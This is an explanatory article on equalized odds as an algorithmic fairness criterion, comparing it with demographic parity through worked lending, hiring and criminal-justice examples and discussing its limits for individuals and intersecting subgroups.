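# Equalized odds: what equal error rates across groups promise to qualified and unqualified individuals

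## Classifiers, error rates and demographic parity

Equalized odds is a requirement in algorithmic fairness for rules that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant on bail. The rule must make mistakes at the same rates in every group defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as a correction to demographic parity, an older and simpler requirement that a rule accept the same share of every group.

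### Decision rules and outcomes

Many of these rules come from machine learning. A lender gives a program the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and the program finds patterns in income, credit history and other features that go with repayment. The result is a classifier, a rule that takes a new applicant's features and returns a yes or a no. Often the program first computes a score, and the lender says yes to everyone above some cutoff. A loan officer working from a checklist uses the same kind of rule, so the definitions below apply to both.

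Three variables are enough to describe how a rule treats groups. Y is the outcome the rule is meant to predict, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and Y = 0 for one who would not. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the decision, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A is the protected attribute. Whether an applicant counts as qualified (Y = 1) or unqualified (Y = 0) depends only on Y. The lender has to predict Y because it does not know Y at the time of the decision.

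Suppose a lender receives 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. (The letter A on its own means the attribute that defines the two groups.) Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified, so the base rates here are 60% and 30%. The gap could come from incomes, past discrimination or bad records of who repaid. The arithmetic would be the same in each case, even if the moral judgment would not.

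### Four kinds of decision and two rates

Each decision is right or wrong and concerns a qualified or an unqualified person, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many group A applicants have each outcome under a rule that accepts 48 of the 60 qualified applicants and 10 of the 40 unqualified ones.

| Group A | Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | Rejected (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | True positives (TP): 48 | False negatives (FN): 12 |
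| Unqualified (Y = 0) | False positives (FP): 10 | True negatives (TN): 30 |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the rule accepts, TP/(TP + FN). Here it is 48/60, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the rule accepts, FP/(FP + TN), which is 10/40, or 25%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how many qualified people the group contains.

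Sources define the false positive rate differently, which can mislead readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait by the number predicted to have it. In the table, that gives 10 of the 58 accepted applicants, or about 17%. Statisticians call this a different quantity, the false discovery rate. It helps a lender estimate how many of its loans will go bad, but it does not give an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) instead divides by the number of people with Y = 0. This is the standard definition and the one equalized odds uses.

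The word "positive" can also mislead, because it means only that the rule predicts Y = 1. In lending, a positive prediction brings a benefit, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant who gets a loan. In criminal justice, Y = 1 usually stands for reoffending, so a positive prediction brings a burden, perhaps higher bail or a longer stay in jail, and a false positive is a person flagged as dangerous who would not have reoffended. A high false positive rate for a group therefore means that its members receive loans they will not repay in lending, but that harmless members are wrongly suspected in criminal justice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining demographic parity in terms of "beneficial predictions".

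A group's overall acceptance rate mixes the two rates, with the base rate as the weight:

acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

For group A in the table, the acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58, which matches the 58 acceptances. Bargh and colleagues base their analysis on this identity, which also shows where demographic parity fails.

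### Demographic parity and its appeal

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence, requires the acceptance rate to be the same in every group. In symbols, for any two groups a and b,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

where the bar reads "given". If the lender accepts 45 of the 100 applicants in group A, it must accept 45 of the 100 in group B. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) calls the demand "seductively straightforward", and part of its attraction is that anyone can check it by counting.

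Checking demographic parity requires no information about the outcome Y. Reliable records of the outcome are often scarce. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research center of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, give this as a main reason why official practice uses demographic parity. When Dutch authorities use profiling to pick people for closer investigation, the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for comparing the make-up of the people picked with that of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this comparison is equivalent to demographic parity.

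Parity also guards against disguised discrimination. A lender that deletes race from its data may still discriminate by race, since neighborhood, shopping habits or browsing history can reveal it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call such features redundant encodings and say parity neutralizes them. Under parity, knowing that a person was accepted reveals nothing about which group the person belongs to, whatever features the rule used.

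There is also a moral case for demographic parity. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, reconstruct it with an example from Reuben Binns in which women's credit histories look worse than men's. Lenders may have forgiven men's late payments more readily, so the records misstate how well women repay. Or the records may be accurate, and women may have had more trouble repaying because more of them were raising children alone. Either way, women would be disadvantaged by something they did not choose, and equal acceptance rates would remove that disadvantage. The argument depends on facts about the source of the gap and, in the second case, on a theory of which social inequalities are unjust. Hertweck and colleagues also argue, with two counterexamples, that parity is not necessarily the right remedy even when the gap is unjust.

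A looser form of parity has had legal weight in American hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced in 1978, an employer may face a discrimination claim if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. A proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

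### Accepting the wrong people

Because the definition of parity leaves out Y, it does not distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones. Suppose the lender accepts 45 qualified applicants from group A and 45 unqualified applicants from group B. Both acceptance rates are 45%, so parity holds. Yet the lender accepted 75% of qualified applicants in group A (45 of 60) and none of the 30 in group B. Among unqualified applicants, it accepted none in group A and about 64% in group B (45 of 70). Parity requires the weighted sum in the identity above to be equal across groups, but the true and false positive rates in that sum can still differ. Group B's false positive rate of 64% can therefore offset its true positive rate of zero.

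No lender has an obvious motive to do this, but Hardt and colleagues note that a milder version can arise without ill will when there is too little training data about one group. Say the lender knows group A well and picks 45 qualified applicants from it, but has so little data on group B that it picks 45 names at random. On average, the group B picks will include 13 or 14 qualified applicants and 31 or 32 unqualified ones. Parity holds, but more than half of group B's qualified applicants are rejected by chance. In a blog post, *approaching fairness* (2016), Moritz Hardt gives an advertising example. A luxury hotel chain shows a promotion to wealthy white people who are likely to visit, and to an equal fraction of Black people, chosen from the less affluent, who are unlikely to visit.

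Dwork and colleagues had already collected cases in which parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to individuals. In one, a minority culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority culture does the opposite. An organization that looks for talent among economics students will find the majority's best students and miss the minority's best, even if it takes equal shares of both groups. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, since the same credential means different things in the two cultures.

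Another case is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, lets them fail, and then cites the failures as a reason to stop considering the group. Picking members at random does the same harm unintentionally. In the lottery above, about 70% of group B's borrowers would default and none of group A's. Dwork and colleagues, citing a private communication, mention that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where audited firms interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

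Parity for a group also does not constrain how decisions are distributed within that group. A lender could give all 45 of group B's loans to men. Dwork and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the protected group is people with HIV and a company wants to avoid those who have developed AIDS. If a tenth of people with HIV have AIDS, the company can put everyone with AIDS in a category along with a tenth of the people without HIV. The category then satisfies parity with respect to HIV status. By refusing to deal with anyone in it, the company excludes every person with AIDS, though it also loses some business from people without HIV.

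Most of these cases are constructed examples. They show that parity doesn't guarantee fairness, but not how often classifiers satisfy parity while treating people unfairly. Dwork and colleagues responded by requiring that similar individuals receive similar treatment. Equalized odds still compares groups, but takes Y into account.

### Forbidding the right decisions

Parity also rules out decisions that look unobjectionable, including perfectly accurate ones whenever base rates differ. If a lender could foresee who would repay and accepted exactly those applicants, it would accept 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. This would violate parity and even fail a four-fifths test, since group B's acceptance rate would be half of group A's.

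If the lender accepts n people from each group, with n between 30 and 60, and chooses as well as possible, it must reject 60 − n qualified applicants in group A. In group B it runs out of qualified applicants at 30 and must accept n − 30 unqualified ones. The total is 30 mistakes for any n in this range and more outside it. Within the range, the choice of n affects only how the mistakes are divided between the groups. At n = 30 they are all rejections of qualified people in group A, and at n = 60 they are all loans to people in group B who will not repay.

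Bargh and colleagues show the same effect with an imperfect classifier. In their invented example, a bank receives 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom will repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom will. The classifier satisfies demographic parity by selecting 30% of each group for further review, and in each group it selects 70% of the applicants who will repay on time. To reach 30% in the young group, it must also select about 26% of the applicants who will not repay on time, compared with 10% in the experienced group. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity.

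Hardt and colleagues consider this objection serious because a perfect prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory". In his post, Hardt sums up both complaints by calling parity "both too strong and too weak", though he grants that it is reasonable in some applications. The objection is strongest where the group difference does not taint what Y records, such as interest in a product. It is weaker in the credit example, where lenders' past leniency toward men may have shaped the repayment records. A rule that predicts those records perfectly would carry the old favoritism forward, so a lender who wanted to avoid that would still have a reason to look at acceptance rates.

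## What equalized odds requires and what it was meant to correct

Equalized odds still compares groups, but does so separately for qualified and unqualified people. Hardt and colleagues say a predictor Ŷ satisfies equalized odds with respect to a protected attribute A and an outcome Y if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. For the lender, this means that once we know whether an applicant would repay, knowing the applicant's group doesn't help us predict the decision.

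### From the definition to two equations

Independence conditional on Y is a statement about people who share the same outcome y. Among them, the probability of being both accepted and in group a is the product of the two separate probabilities:

Equalized odds requires a binary prediction Ŷ to be independent of group membership A given the true outcome Y, so that Pr(Ŷ = 1, A = a | Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) × Pr(A = a | Y = y) for every group a and outcome y. Among qualified people, the chance of a positive prediction is then the same in every group, and the same holds among unqualified people.

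If group a has any members with outcome y, we can divide both sides by Pr(A = a | Y = y), which gives

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y).

The right side does not mention a, so the left side must have the same value in every group. Since Y is either 1 or 0, this yields two equations for any groups a and b:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 0).

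The first equation makes the true positive rates equal, and the second makes the false positive rates equal. The rejection rates are then equal too, because each is one minus the matching acceptance rate. The one-line definition also covers outcomes with more than two values, such as the amount a borrower repays.

Suppose the lender's rule has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

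| | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 34 of 100 |
| Group B | 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 22 of 100 |

Equalized odds holds and demographic parity does not. The decision still depends on group membership, but only because group A has more people who would repay and so gets more loans. Hardt and colleagues say the definition forbids using the protected attribute A as a proxy for the outcome Y. If the lender marked down everyone in group B because only 30% of the group repays, it would reject a larger share of qualified applicants in group B than in group A, and the first equation would fail.

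Hardt and colleagues also say that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in every group. It equalizes the two error rates, but overall accuracy can still differ. In the table, the lender decides correctly on 66 applicants in group A and 78 in group B, because the rule is better at turning down unqualified people than at finding qualified ones, and group B has more unqualified people. Default rates also differ, with about 12% of group A's borrowers defaulting (4 of 34), compared with 32% of group B's (7 of 22).

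### Equal opportunity

A weaker requirement keeps only the first equation. Hardt and colleagues call it equal opportunity and intend it for cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance for people who would default may differ between groups. Hardt (2016) presents this weaker version as central to the approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a post introducing the work to a general audience.

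Without the second equation, a decision rule can treat unqualified people very differently across groups. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct a hiring example in which an employer accepts one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, so equal opportunity holds. The employer also rejects the only unqualified woman and hires 94 of the 95 unqualified men. Makhlouf and colleagues note that the employer would dislike this result, but that someone concerned only about qualified women and men missing out might not find it very serious.

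The second equation matters more when a positive prediction means being fired or jailed, because false positives are then the errors that harm the people judged. Requiring only equal false positive rates is called predictive equality, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend it for such cases, including face recognition in criminal investigations. A rule that satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive equality satisfies equalized odds.

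### Scores

Many lenders work from a score, and choose or change the cutoff later. Hardt and colleagues extend the definition to this case by saying that a score R satisfies equalized odds if R is independent of A given Y. The distribution of scores must be the same in every group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Any single cutoff for all applicants then satisfies equalized odds too, because the share of qualified people above it is the same in every group, and so is the share of unqualified people. Equal error rates at one cutoff don't guarantee that the score satisfies equalized odds, because the rates may differ at another cutoff.

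*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proposes a looser condition for scores. It requires only that qualified people have the same average score in each group (balance for the positive class) and that unqualified people also have the same average score in each group (balance for the negative class). Scores can meet this condition and still give qualified people in different groups unequal chances of being admitted. Suppose every qualified person in group A scores 60, while half of group B's qualified people score 40 and the other half 80. Both averages are 60, but a cutoff of 70 would admit none of group A's qualified people and half of group B's.

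### How it corrects demographic parity

Demographic parity had two faults. It allowed a lender to accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another, and it prohibited perfectly accurate decisions when base rates differed between groups. Equalized odds prohibits that uneven selection and allows perfectly accurate decisions even when base rates differ.

The lender that accepts 45 qualified people from group A and 45 unqualified people from group B violates both equations. So does the lender that accepts 45 qualified people from group A and draws 45 names at random from group B. On average, it accepts 45% of both qualified and unqualified applicants in group B, but 75% of qualified applicants and no unqualified ones in group A. Because each kind of applicant has its own equation, a lender can no longer make up for accepting too few qualified people from a group by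 accepting more unqualified ones.

A perfect rule always satisfies equalized odds, because it accepts every qualified person and no unqualified person in every group, whatever the base rates. Hardt gives the example of heart failure, which is more common in men than in women. A good predictor of heart failure will therefore flag more men, and he considers it neither realistic nor desirable to prevent that. A rule with low error rates comes close to satisfying equalized odds. If it makes the wrong decision about at most 5% of qualified people and 5% of unqualified people in each group, neither error rate can differ between groups by more than five percentage points.

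Parity can also disadvantage people who would repay a loan when base rates are equal. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank lending to a blue group and an orange group that are equally likely to repay but have differently distributed credit scores. Using the same cutoff for both groups puts orange applicants who would repay at a disadvantage, while giving both groups the same number of loans shifts the disadvantage to blue applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity removes the disadvantage by setting the two cutoffs so that the same fraction of applicants who would repay gets a loan in each group. In the simulation, this is almost as profitable as parity.

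As Hardt and colleagues point out, a lender that accepts everyone, rejects everyone or tosses a coin for each applicant also satisfies equalized odds. Because these rules are useless, equalized odds is a constraint to impose on a lender that is also trying to predict well.

### Who bears the cost of poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues also defend equalized odds by its effect on incentives. They describe it as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. On this view, a lender with poor information about a group should bear the cost of it, since the lender can get better information and the applicants usually can't.

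Suppose the lender has good data on group A and can accept 80% of its qualified applicants while accepting 10% of the unqualified ones. Its data on group B are worse, and at the same false positive rate it accepts only 50% of the qualified applicants. With no fairness requirement, the lender accepts 48 qualified applicants from group A and 15 from group B, turning away a fifth of those qualified in group A and half in group B. It loses 15 good customers in group B, but if the group were a tenth of the size, it would lose only one or two, and better data might not be worth the expense.

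Under equalized odds, if the lender keeps the false positive rate at 10% and does not improve its data, it has to lower group A's true positive rate to 50%, and it loses 18 good borrowers there. It would lose the same number if group B had only 10 applicants. Hardt and colleagues make the general point that the loss from predicting badly for a small group is no longer proportional to the group's size. If the lender instead improves its data on group B until it can find 80% of the qualified applicants there too, it keeps the 18 borrowers in group A and gains 9 in group B.

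Under equal opportunity, the lender can leave group A's cutoff alone and lower group B's until it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants there too. The lower cutoff lets in more people who will default, and the lender absorbs those losses until it learns to tell them apart from qualified applicants. Wattenberg and colleagues make the incentive argument for equal opportunity, where it fits best. Under equalized odds, the lender shares the burden with the 18 qualified applicants in group A who lose their loans.

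*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes that decision makers even out error rates by gathering more information about the groups or individuals for whom their predictions are poor. One strategy sets an information budget for each group, and another decides how much to gather for each person while the decision is under way. A willing decision maker therefore has something to try, but it is unclear whether lenders would do so under a legal requirement. Hardt and colleagues offer an argument about incentives, not observations of lenders. In the example, better data would let a lender keep 18 good borrowers and add 9, but if the data cost more than those 27 borrowers are worth, the lender would do better without it.

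### Gaps in acceptance that remain

Equalized odds does not correct for differences in base rates, and some critics think it therefore requires too little. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine 20 men applying for a job, 16 of them qualified, and 20 women, 2 of them qualified. An employer with nine places can satisfy equalized odds by hiring eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women. Half of the qualified people in each group get a job and no unqualified person does. But if the job pays well, the men can afford better schooling for their children, who will then be more likely to qualify for such jobs, so the gap between the groups may grow over time. Makhlouf and colleagues say it is controversial whether this counts against equalized odds, because the issue overlaps with the separate question of how to address unfairness.

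Demographic parity would do more to close the gap. But if the employer filled eight of the nine places with four men and four women, at least two of the women would be unqualified, and their later performance could create the bad track record that critics of parity worry about. To increase the number of qualified women, an employer would have to act before hiring, for example by paying for training.

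The remaining gap can be calculated exactly. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, starts from the same formula for a group's acceptance rate that Bargh and colleagues use. Under equalized odds the two rates are the same in both groups, so when we subtract one group's acceptance rate from the other's, everything cancels except

gap in acceptance rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates.

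In the lending example, the acceptance gap is (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.3 = 0.12, or 34 versus 22 acceptances per hundred. In the hiring example, it is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, or 8 of 20 versus 1 of 20. For any rule that makes some mistakes but does better than chance, the first factor lies between zero and one, so the acceptance gap is smaller than the base-rate gap but does not disappear. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the rule accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a coin toss does. Equalized odds and demographic parity can therefore hold together only in those cases.

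The formula is only partly reassuring for anyone who wants smaller gaps, because the gap in acceptance rates shrinks as a result of the rule's mistakes. As the rule becomes more accurate, the gap widens again toward the full difference in base rates. A lender that predicted perfectly would again accept 60 people from group A and 30 from group B.

It also follows that an imperfect rule cannot both reproduce the full base-rate gap and satisfy equalized odds. McNamara illustrates this with criminal records from Broward County, Florida, using a standard statistical model to predict who would reoffend within two years. In the test data, 54.1% of African-Americans and 39.9% of other people reoffended, close to the model's predicted rates of 55.2% and 40.7%. But among people who did not reoffend, the predicted rate was 47.8% for African-Americans and 36.2% for others. McNamara describes this as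 stereotyping, because the model predicts partly from group trends and wrongs the people who depart from their group's trend.

### The same idea under other names

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) proposed nearly the same requirement at about the same time in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They call a violation of it disparate mistreatment, and describe the work of Hardt and colleagues as concurrent and equivalent. In their example, police might stop any of three men and three women on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. One rule stops two men and two women, so parity holds. However, both men it stops are armed, while it stops one unarmed woman and fails to stop one armed woman.

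Disparate mistreatment is a broader term than equalized odds. Zafar and colleagues list five error rates that a decision maker might want to equalize, and equalized odds covers two of them, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate). The others are the overall error rate, the false discovery rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of rejected people who were qualified. Zafar and colleagues count it as disparate mistreatment if police stops turn up weapons at different rates for different races, but this compares false discovery rates, here the share of stopped people who are unarmed. Police do not learn whether the people they let pass are armed, so records of stops alone cannot show whether equalized odds holds.

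For the same reason, Zafar and colleagues limit the requirement to settings with reliable records of the outcome. Where biased human judgments may have shaped the data, as in recruiting and loan approvals, they see a stronger case for comparing acceptance rates. Hardt and colleagues use lending as their example most often, so the two groups agree more on the definition than on where it applies.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the term error rate balance for scores that predict reoffending. A score has error rate balance at a given cutoff if it wrongly flags the same share of non-reoffenders in each group and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. This is equalized odds for the yes-or-no rule that the cutoff produces, and it need not hold at other cutoffs. Textbooks and recent papers often call equalized odds separation, a term that can also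 include equal opportunity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) lists separation among three prominent criteria of algorithmic fairness. The other two are independence, which is demographic parity, and sufficiency, which holds when people with the same score or decision turn out to be qualified equally often in every group.

### An oblivious test

With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, checking equalized odds requires only eight counts of applicants, one for each combination of group, outcome and decision. Hardt and colleagues call such a requirement oblivious, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the decision (or score), not on which features the lender used, what they mean or how the lender combined them.

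An outside auditor can check for equalized odds without knowing the formula behind a score, which companies often keep secret. The auditor needs only the decisions, matched to people's outcomes and groups. Hardt and colleagues say that going beyond this information would require subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features, which they wanted to avoid. They also advise care in choosing and measuring the outcome, Y, because the measurement may itself be biased.

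The drawback is that two lenders with the same eight counts must get the same verdict, even if one relied on repayment history and the other on applicants' neighborhoods. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this limit with two scenarios that seem to differ in fairness but that no oblivious test can tell apart. They therefore warn that satisfying equalized odds does not conclusively prove fairness, and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They propose using it to find and measure possible problems, which someone who knows the field must then investigate. The shorter version of the paper, presented at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016, omits this warning but refers readers to the full paper for a discussion of the approach's limits.

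Another rule in Zafar and colleagues' police example shows why the warning is needed. It stops one of the two armed men and one of the two armed women, along with the only unarmed man and the only unarmed woman. Men and women have the same error rates, so equalized odds holds. But one of the men and one of the women look the same to the police except for gender. Each has a suspicious bulge in their clothing, and neither is near a crime scene. The rule stops the woman, who is unarmed, and lets the man go, though he has a weapon.

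## How qualified people can be treated badly while error rates match

The rule in the police example satisfied equalized odds but treated two people who looked alike differently, and any rule that makes mistakes can do the same. Equalized odds requires the average chance of acceptance to be the same across groups for qualified people, and likewise for unqualified people, but it does not determine each person's chance.

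### Averages over four cells

Let p be an applicant's chance of acceptance under the lender's rule. p is either 0 or 1 if the rule always gives the same answer to the same application, but it can lie in between if the lender sometimes decides at random. The 200 applicants fall into four cells by group and outcome: 60 qualified and 40 unqualified people in group A, and 30 qualified and 70 unqualified in group B.

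Group B's true positive rate is the chance that the rule accepts someone drawn at random from the group's 30 qualified members. The draw is equally likely to pick any of them, so

true positive rate of group B = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₀) / 30.

The other three rates are averages of the same kind, and equalized odds becomes

average p of A's qualified members = average p of B's qualified members

average p of A's unqualified members = average p of B's unqualified members.

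So the lender has 200 chances to set and only two equations to satisfy. Suppose all 30 qualified people in group B start with a 50% chance of a loan. If the lender lowers one person's chance to 10% and raises another's to 90%, the sum stays the same and equalized odds still holds. The lender can keep shifting chances until 15 people are sure of a loan and 15 are sure of a rejection. There are 155,117,520 ways to choose which 15 get loans, and all of them satisfy equalized odds. The lender can also change the averages, provided it changes them equally in both groups.

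Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, trace the problem to the word "rate", which means an average over a population and so tells any one member little. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in the workshop report *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, write that all requirements that compare statistics across groups give guarantees only to "average" members of the protected groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, go further and write that these requirements "promise essentially nothing" about how a rule will treat an individual.

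Rates close to 0% or 100% give individuals some protection. A true positive rate of 100% protects every qualified person, because an average of chances can be 100% only if every chance is 100%. At 95%, no more than one qualified person in twenty can be certain to be rejected. But these protections depend on how high the rate is, and equalized odds requires only that the rates match across groups.

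### Low rates and reversed decisions

The lender that accepts half of the qualified applicants and a tenth of the unqualified ones in each group satisfies equalized odds. Yet it turns away 45 people who would repay, 30 in group A and 15 in group B, and lends to 11 who will default. Seven of those 11 are in group B, so qualified people there are rejected while unqualified members of their own group get loans. The seven may not gain much either, since a default can leave a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender would still satisfy equalized odds if it accepted only one in ten qualified applicants, as long as it did so in both groups.

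When a positive prediction is a burden, the danger is a high false positive rate. Suppose the 200 people are defendants, Y = 1 means a defendant would reoffend, and a court jails everyone its rule flags. In each group, the court could jail 80% of the people who would reoffend and 60% of those who would not. That puts 24 harmless people from group A in jail and 42 from group B. Equalized odds holds, even though harmless defendants in both groups face a 60% risk of jail on average.

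Equalized odds does not require the true positive rate to be higher than the false positive rate. A lender that accepts 10% of qualified applicants and 50% of unqualified applicants in both groups satisfies it. This lender makes loans to 9 people who will repay and 55 who will not. Group B, which has fewer qualified members, gets 38 loans and group A gets 26. A lender that rejects all 90 qualified applicants and accepts all 110 unqualified ones also satisfies equalized odds, because the true positive rate is 0% and the false positive rate is 100% in both groups.

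Equalized odds allows qualified people to be treated badly because its definition doesn't distinguish between yes and no. If Ŷ is independent of A given Y, then so is 1 − Ŷ, so reversing every decision of a rule that satisfies equalized odds produces another rule that satisfies it. A perfect rule satisfies equalized odds, and so does its reverse, which is wrong about everyone. In court, the reversed rule would jail every defendant who would not reoffend and release every defendant who would, regardless of group.

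### Selection within a group

The lender can also accept 50% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in each group but favor some applicants over others within group B. Suppose women make up half of group B's qualified applicants and half of its unqualified applicants. The lender accepts all 15 qualified men and 7 of the 35 unqualified men, and rejects every woman. Group B's rates are still 50% and 10%, so equalized odds between groups A and B still holds. Yet an unqualified man in group B has a 20% chance of a loan, while a qualified woman has no chance.

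The 15 rejected people could instead be the strongest candidates. All 30 qualified applicants will repay, but some have long, spotless credit histories and others look marginal. Since Y = 1 for all of them, the lender can accept the marginal applicants and reject the rest without changing its true positive rate. Favier and Calders (2024) call this cherry-picking in *Cherry on the Cake*. By their definition, a rule cherry-picks if it can accept one person and reject another from the same group who is more likely to be qualified. The definition excludes comparisons between members of different groups, where past bias or an affirmative action policy might justify the difference.

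False alarms can also all fall on a small subgroup. Suppose the court flags 10% of harmless people in each group, which is seven of the 70 in group B. If those seven are the only homeless people among the 70, the court could be using a rule that flags everyone without a fixed address. Under that rule, a harmless person who is homeless is certain to be flagged and one with a home never is, so no harmless person in group B has a 10% chance of a false alarm, even though 10% is the group's rate.

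### Crossed groups

One response to the lender that rejects group B's women is to require equalized odds between men and women as well as between groups A and B. An example from Kearns and colleagues shows why this may not be enough. They imagine a society with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of blue and green people. A rule jails all blue men and all green women, and no one else. The table applies the rule to 400 people who would not reoffend, with 100 in each combination of race and gender.

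| Harmless people jailed | Blue | Green | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The false positive rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people. If the people who would reoffend are spread over the four combinations of race and gender in the same way, the true positive rate is also 50% for each group, and equalized odds holds for both race and gender. Yet every harmless blue man goes to jail, while every harmless blue woman and every green man who would reoffend stay free. Kearns and colleagues call the equal rates "cold comfort" to the blue men and green women.

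The example goes back to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), who coined the term "fairness gerrymandering" for rules that look fair on each protected attribute but not on combinations of them. In their version, a rule gives a positive prediction only to black men and white women, so it accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women. They add that such a pattern can be intentional or inadvertent.

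The groups do not need to be the same size. Suppose group A has 60 qualified applicants, half of them women, and group B has 15 qualified men and 15 qualified women. The lender gives group A's qualified women a 75% chance of a loan and its qualified men a 25% chance, and it accepts all of group B's qualified men and none of its qualified women. On average, it accepts half of the qualified people in each group. It also accepts an average of 22.5 of the 45 qualified women, all from group A, and 22.5 of the 45 qualified men, 7.5 from group A and 15 from group B. If every unqualified applicant has a 10% chance, equalized odds holds for both group and gender, even though group B's qualified women have no chance of a loan.

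In this example, the gap in true positive rates is zero between the two groups and zero between men and women, but 100 percentage points between group B's men and its women. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out that equal rates on each attribute separately do not limit the gap between combinations. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups when taken one at a time, but 1,024 when all ten are combined.

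A qualified person's rejection does not by itself show that the lender treated that person unfairly. Any rule that makes mistakes is bad for the people it misjudges, and one could always define a subgroup consisting of exactly those people. Kearns and colleagues reject that move as overfitting a fairness constraint, because no imperfect rule could pass such a test. The cases above are worse than ordinary error because the lender shuts out qualified women as a class, or passes over strong candidates for weaker ones. If the lender had instead rejected 15 people whose applications gave no sign that they would repay, the error rates would be the same, but the complaint would be mostly about poor information.

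### Adding an aim of accuracy

Defenders of equalized odds can reply that nobody proposes using it alone. In the method of Hardt and colleagues, the lender assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and chooses the rule with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy equalized odds. A lender using this method would avoid some of the four cases but not all.

A lender that accepts 10% of qualified applicants and 50% of unqualified ones would do better to ignore the applications and give everyone a 10% chance. It would accept just as many qualified people and far fewer unqualified ones. The same argument applies to any rule whose true positive rate is below its false positive rate, so Hardt and colleagues leave such rules out of consideration as worse than random guessing. One could also prohibit them directly. Kearns and colleagues mention a stricter requirement for individuals, proposed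 by other researchers, that includes keeping the false positive rate below the true positive rate.

Low rates are harder to exclude, because the best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on the data. The lender with rates of 50% and 10% makes 45 good loans and 11 bad ones. If a default costs it more than about four times what it earns on a good loan, it would do better to lend to nobody. A stricter cutoff might be profitable, but it would turn away still more qualified people. Similarly, a court that considers a missed reoffender much worse than a false alarm will accept a high false positive rate. Equalized odds can also hold rates down in the group that the lender predicts better, as happened to group A when the lender had poor data on group B.

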